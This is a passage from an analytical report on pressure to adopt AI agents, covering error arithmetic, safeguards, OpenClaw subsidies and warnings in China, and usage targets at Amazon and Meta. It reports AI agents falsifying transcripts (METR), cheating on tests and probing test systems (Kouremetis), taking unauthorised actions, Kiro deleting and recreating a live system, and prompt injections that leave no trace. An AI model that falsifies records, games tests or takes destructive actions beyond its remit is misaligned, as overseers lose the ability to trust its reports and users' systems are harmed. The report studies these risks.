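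METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Companies need to keep logs where agents can't alter them, as the six agencies recommend, because the logs may be the only evidence of what went wrong. METR's account is limited because it investigated on site for six days, lacked data on some activity, and had so much material that it relied heavily on AI agents to read it.

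In a less dramatic example of the problem, a British safety evaluation found that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

### From one step to a whole country

Small error rates add up over the steps of a task and over the number of agents. If each step has a 1% chance of error, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, an agent will fail about 40% of 50-step tasks (1 − 0.99^50). Cutting the error rate per step tenfold, to 0.1%, reduces the failure rate to about 5%.

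Real agents don't fit this model exactly. An agent that notices an error message can try again, which makes 60% too pessimistic. Errors also concentrate in certain tasks, as the repeated runs showed, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task. The calculation still helps explain why an agent that seems excellent at single steps can disappoint on long jobs.

The same multiplication applies to a country's agents. TechNode's figures for China are 4.95 million active agents in 2026 and a projected 197 million in 2030. The other inputs below are assumptions, because nobody has measured them.

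| | Active agents | Actions per agent per day (assumed) | Serious failures per action (assumed) | Serious failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4.95 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 49,500 |
| 2030, half the rate | 197 million | 100 | 1 in 20,000 | 985,000 |
| 2030, a fortieth of the rate | 197 million | 100 | 1 in 400,000 | 49,250 |

If agents' failure rate halves by 2030, the daily total still rises about twentyfold. To keep the total level, the rate would have to fall by a factor of about 40. These totals depend heavily on the assumed rate. At one serious failure per million actions, China would have 495 a day in 2026 instead of 49,500. The comparison between the rows is more dependable because it doesn't require knowing today's rate.

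The total cost also depends on how bad each failure is:

daily harm = agents × actions per agent × failure rate × harm per failure

An adoption target mainly raises the first two terms. It might lower the third if companies report faults and developers fix them. Staged deployment mostly lowers the last term. It may also lower the failure rate for a while, because companies start with the tasks their agents handle best. The rate could rise again as they move on to harder tasks.

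If the average serious failure costs $1,000 in 2026, the total is $49.5 million a day. At the same average, 985,000 failures a day in 2030 would cost $985 million. If companies used spending limits and narrower access to reduce the average loss to $50, the 2030 total would be about $49.3 million, almost the same as in 2026. These limits could therefore in principle offset a large increase in use, even if the agents improved only modestly. They would do much less to reduce the harm from a leak of customer records, which a spending limit doesn't cap, or from an attack that hits thousands of companies on the same day.

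### Do approval and narrow access work?

Of the studies here, Kouremetis's experiment comes closest to a controlled test of a safeguard. It tested telling the agent not to cheat, which is about the easiest safeguard to add. Each model attempted the tasks with no rule, with a short rule, and with a detailed list of prohibited behaviour that threatened automatic failure. The detailed version cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more with the instructions than without them. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's computer systems.

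A company could add such a rule to its purchasing agent in a minute, and on this evidence it probably should. But it shouldn't rely on the rule where a failure would be expensive. If the agent mustn't change bank details, it is safer to give it an account that can't change them. Kouremetis didn't test restrictions of that kind, so there is no comparable estimate of how much they help. Technical barriers can also fail, as the Hugging Face incident showed, especially when their designers didn't expect an agent to look for a way around them.

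The evidence on human approval is observational. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks its user to approve each action unless the user switches this off. New users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

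Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, since people who had stopped paying attention wouldn't interrupt more often. But some users may have tired of approving each step, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. The data don't link approval to later mistakes, so they can't show which way of supervising catches more mistakes. Anthropic acknowledged in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) that less human oversight leaves agents more room to misread what users want.

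Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Results can therefore improve while people intervene less, but the product was improving throughout the period, so the interventions may still have been useful.

The value of approval depends heavily on the reviewer's attention. In the earlier 50-step task, a reviewer could check the work after every ten steps. If the reviewer spots a mistake, the agent undoes those ten steps and repeats them.

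| Share of faulty ten-step blocks the reviewer catches | Chance that the whole task ends up correct |
|---|---|
| No review | 60% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% |

A reviewer who approves by habit and catches 10% of the faulty blocks adds three percentage points, but does nearly the same amount of clicking as one who catches 90%. The calculation also assumes that the agent can undo its mistakes. If the agent has sent a payment by the seventh step, finding the error at the tenth is too late, so the company needs to place checks before irreversible actions instead of at regular intervals.

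Prompt injection makes the reviewer's job harder. Dziemian and colleagues point out that agents' logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, and the contest rewarded attacks that left no trace in the final reply. A manager who approves payments based on the agent's own summary offers little protection against such an attack. Checking the payee against a separate list of suppliers would offer more.

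Review also costs money, and companies may leave this cost out when they compare agents with staff. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends dividing total cost, including failed attempts, recovery and review, by the number of successes. For example, an agent might cost $0.50 per order and get 60 out of 100 right. Counting only the agent's cost, each success costs $0.83. If checking each order takes $2 of a clerk's time and fixing each failure costs $10, the 100 orders cost $650 and each success costs $10.83. A company under pressure to show savings from agents therefore has a reason to cut the checking first.

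No one seems to have tested phased release directly. The repeated-run tests offer some indirect support, because they show that an agent can be dependable at one task and very unreliable at the next. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes setting minimum acceptable results before the test runs begin, a step missing from the six agencies' guidance. A manager with a December deadline would find it harder to lower a minimum already on file. The paper would also keep the measures separate, so that a good success rate can't make up for a bad record on prohibited actions.

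### Comparing firms with and without targets

None of these tests or field studies compares failure rates between countries or firms with and without adoption targets. Gray Swan compares models, Anthropic's data come from a single developer, and the incident reports count failures without a total to compare them with. It is therefore unknown whether adoption targets make agents fail more often. There is a stronger case that targets raise the total number of failures, but it is based on arithmetic (more use at the same failure rate produces more failures) and on earlier programmes such as home insulation.

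A proper comparison would need every firm to define a serious failure the same way and count the actions each agent took. It would also need a record of what each agent was allowed to do, because a firm that lets its agents make payments will have worse failures than one that only lets them draft orders, whatever its government's targets. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends that researchers also record the model, tools, memory and limits of human control. Otherwise, a difference between two firms might only reflect that one uses GPT-6.2 Astra and the other uses Gemini 3.8 Flash.

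Researchers wouldn't need an enormous number of firms to detect an effect. Suppose they followed two groups of 100 firms, one with a target and one without, and each firm ran ten agents that took 100 actions a day. At the assumed rate of one serious failure per 10,000 actions, each group would have about 300 failures a month. If targets doubled the rate, the difference would be clear within a month. A 10% increase would take about half a year to detect, and longer if failures came in clusters, which they probably would.

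Getting honest reports would be harder. Firms under a target have more to lose by admitting failures, so they might report fewer failures than other firms even if they had more. Researchers could partly correct for this by checking the reports against bank and insurance records.

Firms that accept a target may also differ from the rest in other ways. Comparing changes over time, as the studies of Chinese industrial policy did, would account for some of these differences. A lottery would be better. If a Chinese city had more applicants for model vouchers than it could fund, it could pick the winners at random and compare their failures with the losers' over the following year. That would test the effect of a subsidy rather than a target, but subsidies are one of the main ways a target affects private firms. The UAE could similarly connect federal entities to its new AI assistant, Mira, in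 random order and publish their error records as it goes.

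## Case report: subsidies and security warnings for OpenClaw in China

In March 2026 several Chinese districts proposed to pay companies for using OpenClaw, an AI agent that central security bodies were warning them about. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw as open-source software in November 2025. Gordon (2026), in *‘Raise a lobster’*, explains that it has no AI model of its own. The user picks one, and OpenClaw adds the parts that turn it into an agent. It runs on the user's own computer, so with broad permissions it can read, send or delete much of what the user can. Chinese users called setting one up "raising a lobster", after the red lobster in its logo.

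### A warning before the craze

The first official warning came a month before the districts' drafts. On 5 February the National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry (MIIT) runs, warned that OpenClaw's default settings left it open to attacks and data leaks, CGTN (2026) reported.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* mapped installations visible from the public internet at the end of January and found the most in the United States, followed by China. By mid-March, China had 85,000 active installations and the United States had 48,900, according to the security company SecurityScorecard. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites SecurityScorecard's figures in *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine*.

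These counts are rough. According to longform.social, SecurityScorecard reported 135,000 installations in February, while Censys confirmed only 63,070 on 31 March. Longform.social also points out that closing one network port removes an installation from the count while the software keeps running. A falling count could therefore mean better security instead of fewer users.

Nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's Shenzhen headquarters on a Friday in March to have engineers install OpenClaw on their laptops. This was probably 6 March, because Reuters reporter Baptista described such a session three days later. If so, they queued the day before the first district published its draft.

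### What the districts offered

Shenzhen's Longgang district published ten draft measures on 7 March, Wuxi's high-tech zone published twelve on 9 March, and Shenzhen's Longhua district followed on 10 March. The Longgang amounts below come from the district government's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施*, the Wuxi amounts from Zhang's *China's Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity*, and the Longhua amounts from Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026). A "one-person company" is a business whose founder uses AI in place of staff.

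| District | What the money was for | Maximum (yuan) | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longgang | Buying or building an OpenClaw system | 2 million a year per firm, and 40% of the project's cost | Voucher |
| Longgang | Contributing code, industry add-ons or robot applications | 2 million | Subsidy |
| Longgang | Demonstration projects | 1 million, and 30% of spending | One-off award |
| Longgang | Seed-stage one-person companies | 10 million | Equity investment |
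| Wuxi | Breakthroughs, such as robots or automated inspection | 5 million | Award |
| Wuxi | Demonstration projects | 2 million | Grant |
| Wuxi | Cloud platforms that deploy OpenClaw for free | 1 million | Grant |
| Wuxi | One-person companies | 300,000 a year | Subsidy |
| Longhua | Public service platforms for the agent industry | 20 million | Subsidy |
| Longhua | Selected uses of agents | 4 million | Subsidy |

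The largest sums weren't for ordinary users. Longgang proposed to invest its 10 million yuan in return for a share of the company, though Gordon describes the money as grants. Wuxi's 5 million yuan required a technical breakthrough, so a furniture maker that only wanted a purchasing agent couldn't have claimed it. The relevant offer for such a firm was Longgang's voucher, which would have paid up to 200,000 yuan toward a 500,000 yuan project. A firm would have had to spend 5 million yuan to get the full 2 million.

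Longgang attached no security condition to the voucher, so a firm would have received the same amount for an agent that drafts orders as for one with full access to its bank account. Wuxi was more careful. According to Baptista, it told cloud platforms that provide OpenClaw to block access to sensitive data directories, and planned to explore a compliance centre. Longhua went further in one respect by offering up to 5 million yuan to companies that completed a central compliance step, getting their algorithms onto a filing list kept by the national cyberspace regulator.

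Cheng (2026), in *China's OpenClaw push*, counted six districts that had draft packages within a week. Hefei's high-tech zone, Changshu, Hangzhou's Xiaoshan and Nanjing's Qixia had joined Longgang and Wuxi. The packages were nearly identical, offering free deployment, cheap computing power and help for one-person companies. Hefei offered up to 10 million yuan.

### Drafts without visible payments

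All of this was still only proposed. Longgang left the start date blank in its draft and took comments until 6 April, according to Coinlive. As of early December 2026, no adopted version or record of payments under it appears to be public. It is also unclear what happened to the other OpenClaw drafts.

Missing payment records don't prove that Longgang dropped the plan. Under the district's rules for an earlier AI support scheme, companies claim for the previous year's spending, with contracts, invoices and proof of delivery. If claims exceed the budget, the district cuts all payments proportionally. If the vouchers worked the same way, a firm that bought an agent in spring 2026 might not receive any money until 2027, and might get less than 40%.

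Some help arrived sooner, on 14 March, when Longgang held an OpenClaw conference with the AI company Moonshot, whose engineers installed the software for free, according to Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China’s local governments*. The conference took place four days after a second central body issued a warning.

### Warnings from the centre

On 10 March the national emergency response team for computer networks called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile", China Daily (2026) reported. The team noted that all the major Chinese cloud platforms offered one-click deployment. It warned of stolen login details, accidentally deleted data and malicious plugins, according to TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026).

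A day later the vulnerability database published more practical advice for firms, the "six dos and six don'ts". It told companies to run OpenClaw on a separate part of the network, ban unapproved agents from internal systems, grant the fewest permissions possible and keep complete logs. For software and maintenance work, it also called for human approval of important operations and a ban on administrator rights. Chinese firms therefore had cautious domestic guidance seven weeks before the six allied agencies made similar recommendations.

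Another alert, carried by Huanqiu, cited more than 80 known security flaws and warned industrial companies that an agent with control over production could ignore its operators, stop a line or damage equipment. Meanwhile, Wuxi proposed 500,000 yuan for OpenClaw-based models that inspect products and predict when machines need maintenance. A firm could heed the alert and still build such models by letting the agent read sensor data without controlling the machines, but Wuxi could have ensured this only by making it a condition of the funding.

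On 22 March the emergency response team and an industry association published fuller guidelines for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reported that many installations were directly exposed to the public internet.

The limits on state bodies are less well documented. Gordon cites a Bloomberg report of 11 March that government agencies and state-owned enterprises had received warnings against installing OpenClaw on work devices. CFR describes bans in several schools and for state-owned enterprises, but for finance it mentions only safety guidance from industry groups.

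The government of Futian, another Shenzhen district, was running its own version at the time. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) describes an agent that reviews seven types of document for health permit changes and gives staff an opinion within minutes. This review used to take staff up to a day. Staff still make the decision, and the agent runs inside the government's external network. Futian's use looks fairly cautious, which suggests that the warnings were more about unapproved installations on work computers than about agents in government generally.

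### What went wrong for users

Liao and Chen (2026) reported in *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* that improper installation and use had caused some serious security problems by 10 March. Users who called themselves "lobster victims" complained of agents that deleted documents or did not follow instructions. OECD's *Widespread Security Incidents and Risks from OpenClaw AI Agent in China* (2026) lists data leaks, fraud and attackers taking control of systems, but it is an AI-written summary and gives no count.

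The repair trade offers indirect evidence of failures. Engineers charged 500 yuan to install OpenClaw at a customer's home or office. Less than a week into the craze, others were advertising home removal for 299 yuan, according to City News Service's *OpenClaw Frenzy Fades* (2026). Taipei Times (2026) reported that by April some installers had moved on to recovering accidentally deleted files. People wouldn't pay for file recovery if deletions never happened, but some may have removed OpenClaw out of boredom or fear. No official body seems to have published the number of incidents, so nobody can calculate a failure rate for OpenClaw in China.

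### Why firms heard both messages

District officials stood to gain a lot from a quick announcement. Cheng argues that high-tech zones used to compete for companies and staff, and now also compete over how many agents run in their area and how much computing power they use. An official in an eastern province told Nikkei Asia that many of the moves were "simply following the trend", and that governments may seem to lag behind if they don't talk about AI. Her government had pushed the Chinese model DeepSeek a year earlier and had since mostly switched to another model.

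Districts could also use national policy to justify their subsidies. Longgang presented its draft as carrying out "AI+" and a Shenzhen plan for one-person companies. That plan aims for more than ten communities of such companies by the end of 2027, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen Action Plan for Building a Pioneer AI OPC Entrepreneurship Ecosystem (2026-2027)* (2026). But Longgang didn't cite the 70% penetration target, so the episode is better evidence of how districts respond to a national campaign than of how the target itself affects them.

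The security bodies had different worries. If attackers break into thousands of computers through a popular agent, people will ask why the emergency response team didn't warn them, but few will credit the team for new startups in Longgang. Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026) places the team under the cyberspace regulator, which had no share in the districts' gains.

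Support for AI agents came from central as well as local government. MIIT runs the database that issued the warnings, but it also promotes agents in manufacturing. A state-backed supercomputing platform gave each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens, the units of text that models process, according to China Policy's *China’s OpenClaw boom*. At 500,000 tokens per task, a plausible figure given CFR's estimates, that would cover about 20 tasks. On 16 March, after both March warnings, Guangdong province issued a plan to support one-person AI companies, as *18 measures to boost OPC!* (2026) describes.

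The subsidy and the security warnings could both affect a Longgang firm's budget. For example, a firm might spend 500,000 yuan on an agent and another 100,000 on a separate network, logging and tests. If the district counts the security work as part of the project, the voucher covers up to 40,000 of that 100,000. If it doesn't, the firm pays for all of the security work and has more reason to skip it. Longgang's draft refers only to total project investment, so it's unclear whether security work counts.

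### Hosted and restricted versions

Within weeks, Tencent, Huawei, Moonshot and other vendors responded with one-click versions that used Chinese models, so that data stayed on the user's computer or on servers in China. Nikkei Asia suggests this should settle many of Beijing's concerns about data security. These versions do little about excessive permissions, though, because an agent running on a Chinese model can still delete the wrong folder. One-click installation also removed a technical hurdle that had probably kept some inexperienced users away.

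Later products dealt with permissions more directly. According to DoNews' *openclaw*, Baidu launched DuMate, a version for companies, on 22 March with a sealed-off environment, authorisation of actions and permission controls, and Tencent Cloud released ClawPro on 2 April with four layers of security. These are product descriptions, and no public test has checked whether the controls stop attacks. Vendors still had commercial reasons to add them, since a company whose security staff had read the March warnings would be unlikely to buy an agent without them.

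An OpenClaw update on 24 March changed how plugins worked and disabled many of them at once, including one for the messaging app WeChat. The damage was minor, but it came from a shared fault that careful permissions at each firm wouldn't have prevented.

### After the May rules

The national agent rules of 8 May covered both promotion and safeguards, and later local measures were less tied to OpenClaw. Yangpu District government's *关于支持打造OPC超级个体社区的若干措施* (2026), a support package for one-person companies in Shanghai, took effect five days after the rules. In Beijing, Dongcheng District government's *东城区关于支持OPC高质量发展的若干措施* is a draft that would refund half of such companies' spending on models or computing power, up to 1 million yuan. Supporting AI tools in general is more sensible than backing one program, though neither measure shows that the May rules caused the change. On 20 May, Alibaba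 released MuleRun, a hosted service whose agents are meant to run code safely.

The craze had ended by September. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that the United States again had more installations than China, and that a Chinese technology outlet blamed the decline on the software's difficulty and high token costs. CFR estimates that an agent can use five to thirty times as many tokens per task as a chat. Neither account attributes the decline to the warnings or the May rules.

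It is hard to tell whether the subsidies or the warnings had much effect. Use was surging before the first draft appeared, and the districts that offered money were already technology hubs, so high adoption there would be weak evidence that the subsidies worked. The United States regained its lead, apparently without a similar wave of local subsidies, which suggests that they weren't decisive. The warnings may have prevented many break-ins, but nobody knows how many there would have been without them. It would help to compare installations and incidents in Longgang with those in similar districts that made no offer, but no such figures are public.

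### Poor coordination or a division of work

Most of the evidence for a failure of coordination comes from Longgang. The district published its draft a month after the first warning but did not mention security in it, then hosted free installations days after the second warning. A small firm that followed the district's advice and missed the central alerts could have ended up with an exposed agent.

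CFR takes a more favourable view, counting a "coordinated regulatory apparatus" among China's advantages. Cheng similarly sees Beijing and Shanghai as setting boundaries while other cities' districts experimented. The timing gives this view some support, since the emergency response team issued its alert three days after Longgang's draft, vendors had restricted versions on sale within a month, and national rules followed in May. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China’s AI Commitment* credits a user backlash for prompting regulators to act, but the February warning shows that they hadn't simply waited for complaints.

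The arrangement probably worked better for state enterprises and large companies, which received direct warnings or could buy a restricted version, than for individuals and small firms. The limits also appeared in a separate document from the subsidies. Longgang could fix this with little extra work, because its earlier scheme already requires invoices and proof of delivery. Before paying a voucher, the district could also require evidence that the agent has restricted permissions and complete logs. If it publishes a final version, such a condition would be the clearest sign that the central warnings had changed local policy.

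## Case report: usage targets inside Amazon and Meta

Large technology companies provide better evidence than Longgang's vouchers of how people respond to pressure to adopt AI, because their software can log each employee's use of it. In 2025 and 2026, several of these companies used the logs to set targets or compile rankings.

A company should find a usage target easier to run than a government. Amazon can count its developers' AI use automatically, while a Chinese county has to rely on what firms report. Amazon also pays for the AI its staff use, so it has a reason to look for waste, and it can drop a bad measure within months. Gaming of the targets inside these companies is therefore a bad sign for governments. But the comparison is limited, because an Amazon employee who wastes AI spends Amazon's money, whereas a firm under a national target usually spends some of its own.

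### Amazon's goal and the December outage

Amazon launched Kiro, an agent that writes and changes software, in July 2025. Amazon's leaders set a goal for 80% of developers to use AI for coding each week and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon has not publicly stated a penalty for missing the goal, so it is a target rather than a quota. It measures how many developers use AI, not how much authority they give it.

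In mid-December 2025 a system at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported the cause in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises its account. Engineers let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that such changes normally require. The newspaper also described a second outage, involving the tool Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

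Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. It also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

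Amazon also called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon (*Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*). The disagreement over whether there were one or two incidents is therefore partly about which division had the second.

The two accounts of what caused the December incident can be reconciled. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have made the same mistake by hand. But TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that the company neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted a live system. If it did, the agent made a bad decision that its permissions allowed it to carry out. Least privilege would have limited the damage in either case.

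No source shows that the 80% goal caused the outage. Nobody has reported why the engineer used Kiro for that job, or whether they would have done so without the goal. AWS also had a more serious 15-hour outage in October 2025, which Amazon blamed on a bug in its automation software.

### Safeguards after the fact

Amazon says it added numerous safeguards after December, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Decoder also mentions staff training. Peer review corresponds to the human approval that the six allied agencies recommend before serious actions. But the order was the reverse of staged deployment. According to the Financial Times, Kiro started with an engineer's permissions and no second approval, and Amazon added this check only after an outage.

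In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour outage that kept shoppers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document about the problems. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but somebody deleted that reference before the meeting about them. Amazon said that only one incident involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

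Amazon also denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical retail systems, with two reviews before each change. Both accounts could be true if the reset covered every change, whether or not the engineer used AI.

### How staff raised their numbers

In 2026 Amazon also began tracking employees' token use on internal leaderboards. The leaderboards give developers a reason to keep using AI after a single use has counted them toward the 80% goal for the week, because using more tokens can raise their rank.

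Some staff did this by giving unnecessary tasks to agents built with MeshClaw, an in-house tool. These agents can sort email and trigger code deployments, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. This could be riskier than relabelling an old script as an agent, because a real agent has real permissions even when its task is pointless. There seems to be no record of this practice causing an accident at Amazon.

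Roytburg (2026) reported in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that Amazon told employees the rankings wouldn't affect performance reviews, but several believed managers were watching anyway. One employee told 404 Media, in *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated*, that they cheated after management said they weren't using AI enough. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* adds that this criticism came in a performance review. This is one anonymous account, but it shows why a promise not to use the rankings in reviews may not reassure employees.

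The ranking, KiroRank, scored activity on the Kiro platform until Amazon shut it down on 29 May 2026. A spokesperson described it as an unapproved test version that a group of employees had built, according to Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating*. Amazon's internal announcement said the ranking had achieved its purpose of encouraging AI use. Senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." He said the dashboard was well-intentioned but had created extra costs, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Amazon hasn't published the amount.

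Meta's ranking, "Claudeonomics", was also an employee's project. It covered more than 85,000 staff, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". It logged just over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million per employee. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average. At 500,000 tokens per task, that would be 13 tasks a minute, day and night, far more than one person could check. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that some staff left agents running for hours.

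Estimates of the cost depend on the price per token. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, assumed a price of $5 per million tokens and estimated that the top user alone cost more than $1.4 million. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, estimated the whole company's use at $900 million at list prices, or perhaps over $100 million after a bulk discount. These figures include useful work, and nobody has separated out the waste. The evidence that careless use caused damage is suggestive, but it rests on one Meta engineer's impression. The engineer told Gergely that careless AI-written code appeared to have caused some outages, and that the person responsible for one seemed more interested in volume than quality.

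The employee took Claudeonomics down in April, two days after The Information reported on it. Meta told Munis that it hadn't asked for the removal. The company had no published token quota, but it had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and it kept a separate official dashboard for engineers.

### Getting hesitant people to start

The case for measuring use is that many people won't try a new tool otherwise. Google's DORA group, which studies what makes software teams effective, found that about 30% of developers trust AI output little or not at all. In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, written for the group, Conaway (2026) grants that a leaderboard can get such developers to experiment and identify skilled users who could teach others, but thinks the waste, stress and unreviewed code usually outweigh these benefits.

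Shopify seems to have kept more of the benefit. It built a token leaderboard in 2025, then renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Its head of engineering asks the biggest spenders what they are working on, and the company can cut off access when someone's daily spending jumps. Gergely reports that this caught runaway agents and exposed bugs in Shopify's systems, although the evidence comes from Shopify itself.

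The best evidence on both sides comes from a medical-device company in China that used a true quota. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied about 5,000 employees there who had access to an internal AI assistant, which was a chatbot rather than an agent. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required 200 queries a month, with a warning for the first failure and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of monthly pay, for repeated failures. Another 31.2% of employees tried the assistant in the next month and 9.1% in the month after, bringing the total to about 55%.

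Many of them did only what the rule required. Among employees who used the assistant at all, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Queries surged near the end of each month. Gong and colleagues had the text of every query and found that 31% were repeated or unrelated to work.

After complaints, headquarters halved the requirement to 100. Some branches switched at once, others later, and 15 kept the old rule until the end of 2025, so Gong and colleagues could compare them month by month. The lower quota cut queries by about 30%. Repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of that drop, while useful queries barely changed. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

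The sales result is surprisingly large. Queries fell by an average of 29 a month, which would free less than two and a half hours at five minutes per query. Salespeople may have cut back more than average or used the assistant better, but branches that switched early may also have differed in some unmeasured way. Sales had followed similar trends before the switch, which makes the second explanation less likely. The finding about wasted queries is better supported because it comes directly from the logs.

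### A target for output instead of use

One software company based its target on results. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, and it is merged when the change is added to that code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there.

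| | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Output reached the target in the tenth month, but it changed little when the officer announced the target. The gains came as each developer started using AI and then used it more. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 46% to AI use and the rest of the doubling to company-wide trends that they couldn't separate. They also looked for gaming. Developers could have raised the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the pieces got larger, and bug fixes and new features grew at least as fast as routine maintenance. This is good evidence that developers did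 more work, but it doesn't show whether the work was worth doing.

The safety results are less reassuring. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests merged or closed without any human review rose from 11% before the goal to about 32% by April 2026, so the number without review rose about ninefold. The share of pull requests that developers later had to reverse stayed flat, so the number of reversals roughly tripled.

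Mandatory peer review, Amazon's main safeguard, is much less effective if each reviewer has twice as many changes to read. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an Amazon engineer says people rely on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". Amazon's review rule might prevent that for live systems, but only if the company gives reviewers enough time.

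He and colleagues studied a single company that was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use, so other firms might gain less. Of this evidence, their study comes closest to linking a mandate with software defects, but it has no comparison company without a mandate, and a count of reversals misses undiscovered faults.

### Measuring useful and safe use

By June 2026 several companies had moved from encouraging AI use to limiting it. Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools by April and then capped employees at $1,500 a month per tool, according to The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’*. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites reports that Meta gave token use less weight in employee evaluations in September, and that an Amazon memo in October told engineers to be more selective about using AI. Caps control spending but restrict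 useful as well as wasteful use.

Amazon replaced KiroRank's score with "normalised deployments", which count AI-assisted code that ships, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*. A simulation in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) supports this kind of change. Agents told to get correct results at the lowest cost spent much less than agents told to use as many tokens as possible, and did slightly better on software problems. But the agents were following instructions, so the simulation can't show how employees would respond to the same incentives.

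Shipped code is closer to what Amazon wants than tokens are, but a change that later takes down a service still adds to the count. Conaway suggests also tracking the cost of each accepted change and how much code needs reworking. Measuring safety would require at least two more counts, of changes that went live without a human reading them and changes that caused an incident. A government could ask firms for the same figures on their agents' work. That would take more effort than asking whether a firm uses agents, but much of the data may already exist. Gong and colleagues found the wasted queries in logs that the company already kept but headquarters hadn't examined before it changed the quota.

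## What each approach means for international safety coordination

Amazon could shut down its AI ranking without worrying much about what Meta did with its own. But a government that wants to slow the spread of agents has to consider its rivals, which might gain markets or military strength if they keep going. A simple game-theory model shows when this worry leads both sides to move too fast.

### A game between two states

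Suppose two states each choose between staging deployment, as the allied guidance recommends, and rushing it. The illustrative numbers below show what the first state gets, counting everything its government cares about, such as growth, security and prestige.

| | The other state stages | The other state rushes |
|---|---|---|
| This state stages | 3 | 1 |
| This state rushes | 4 | 2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each state gets 1 more by rushing than by staging, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both staged.

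If agent failures cause a domestic loss of 1.5 for each state that rushes, a lone rusher gets 2.5 instead of 4, and two rushers get 0.5 each. Staging is then better whether the other state stages (3 against 2.5) or rushes (1 against 0.5), so both states stage without a treaty. This holds whenever the loss is greater than 1.

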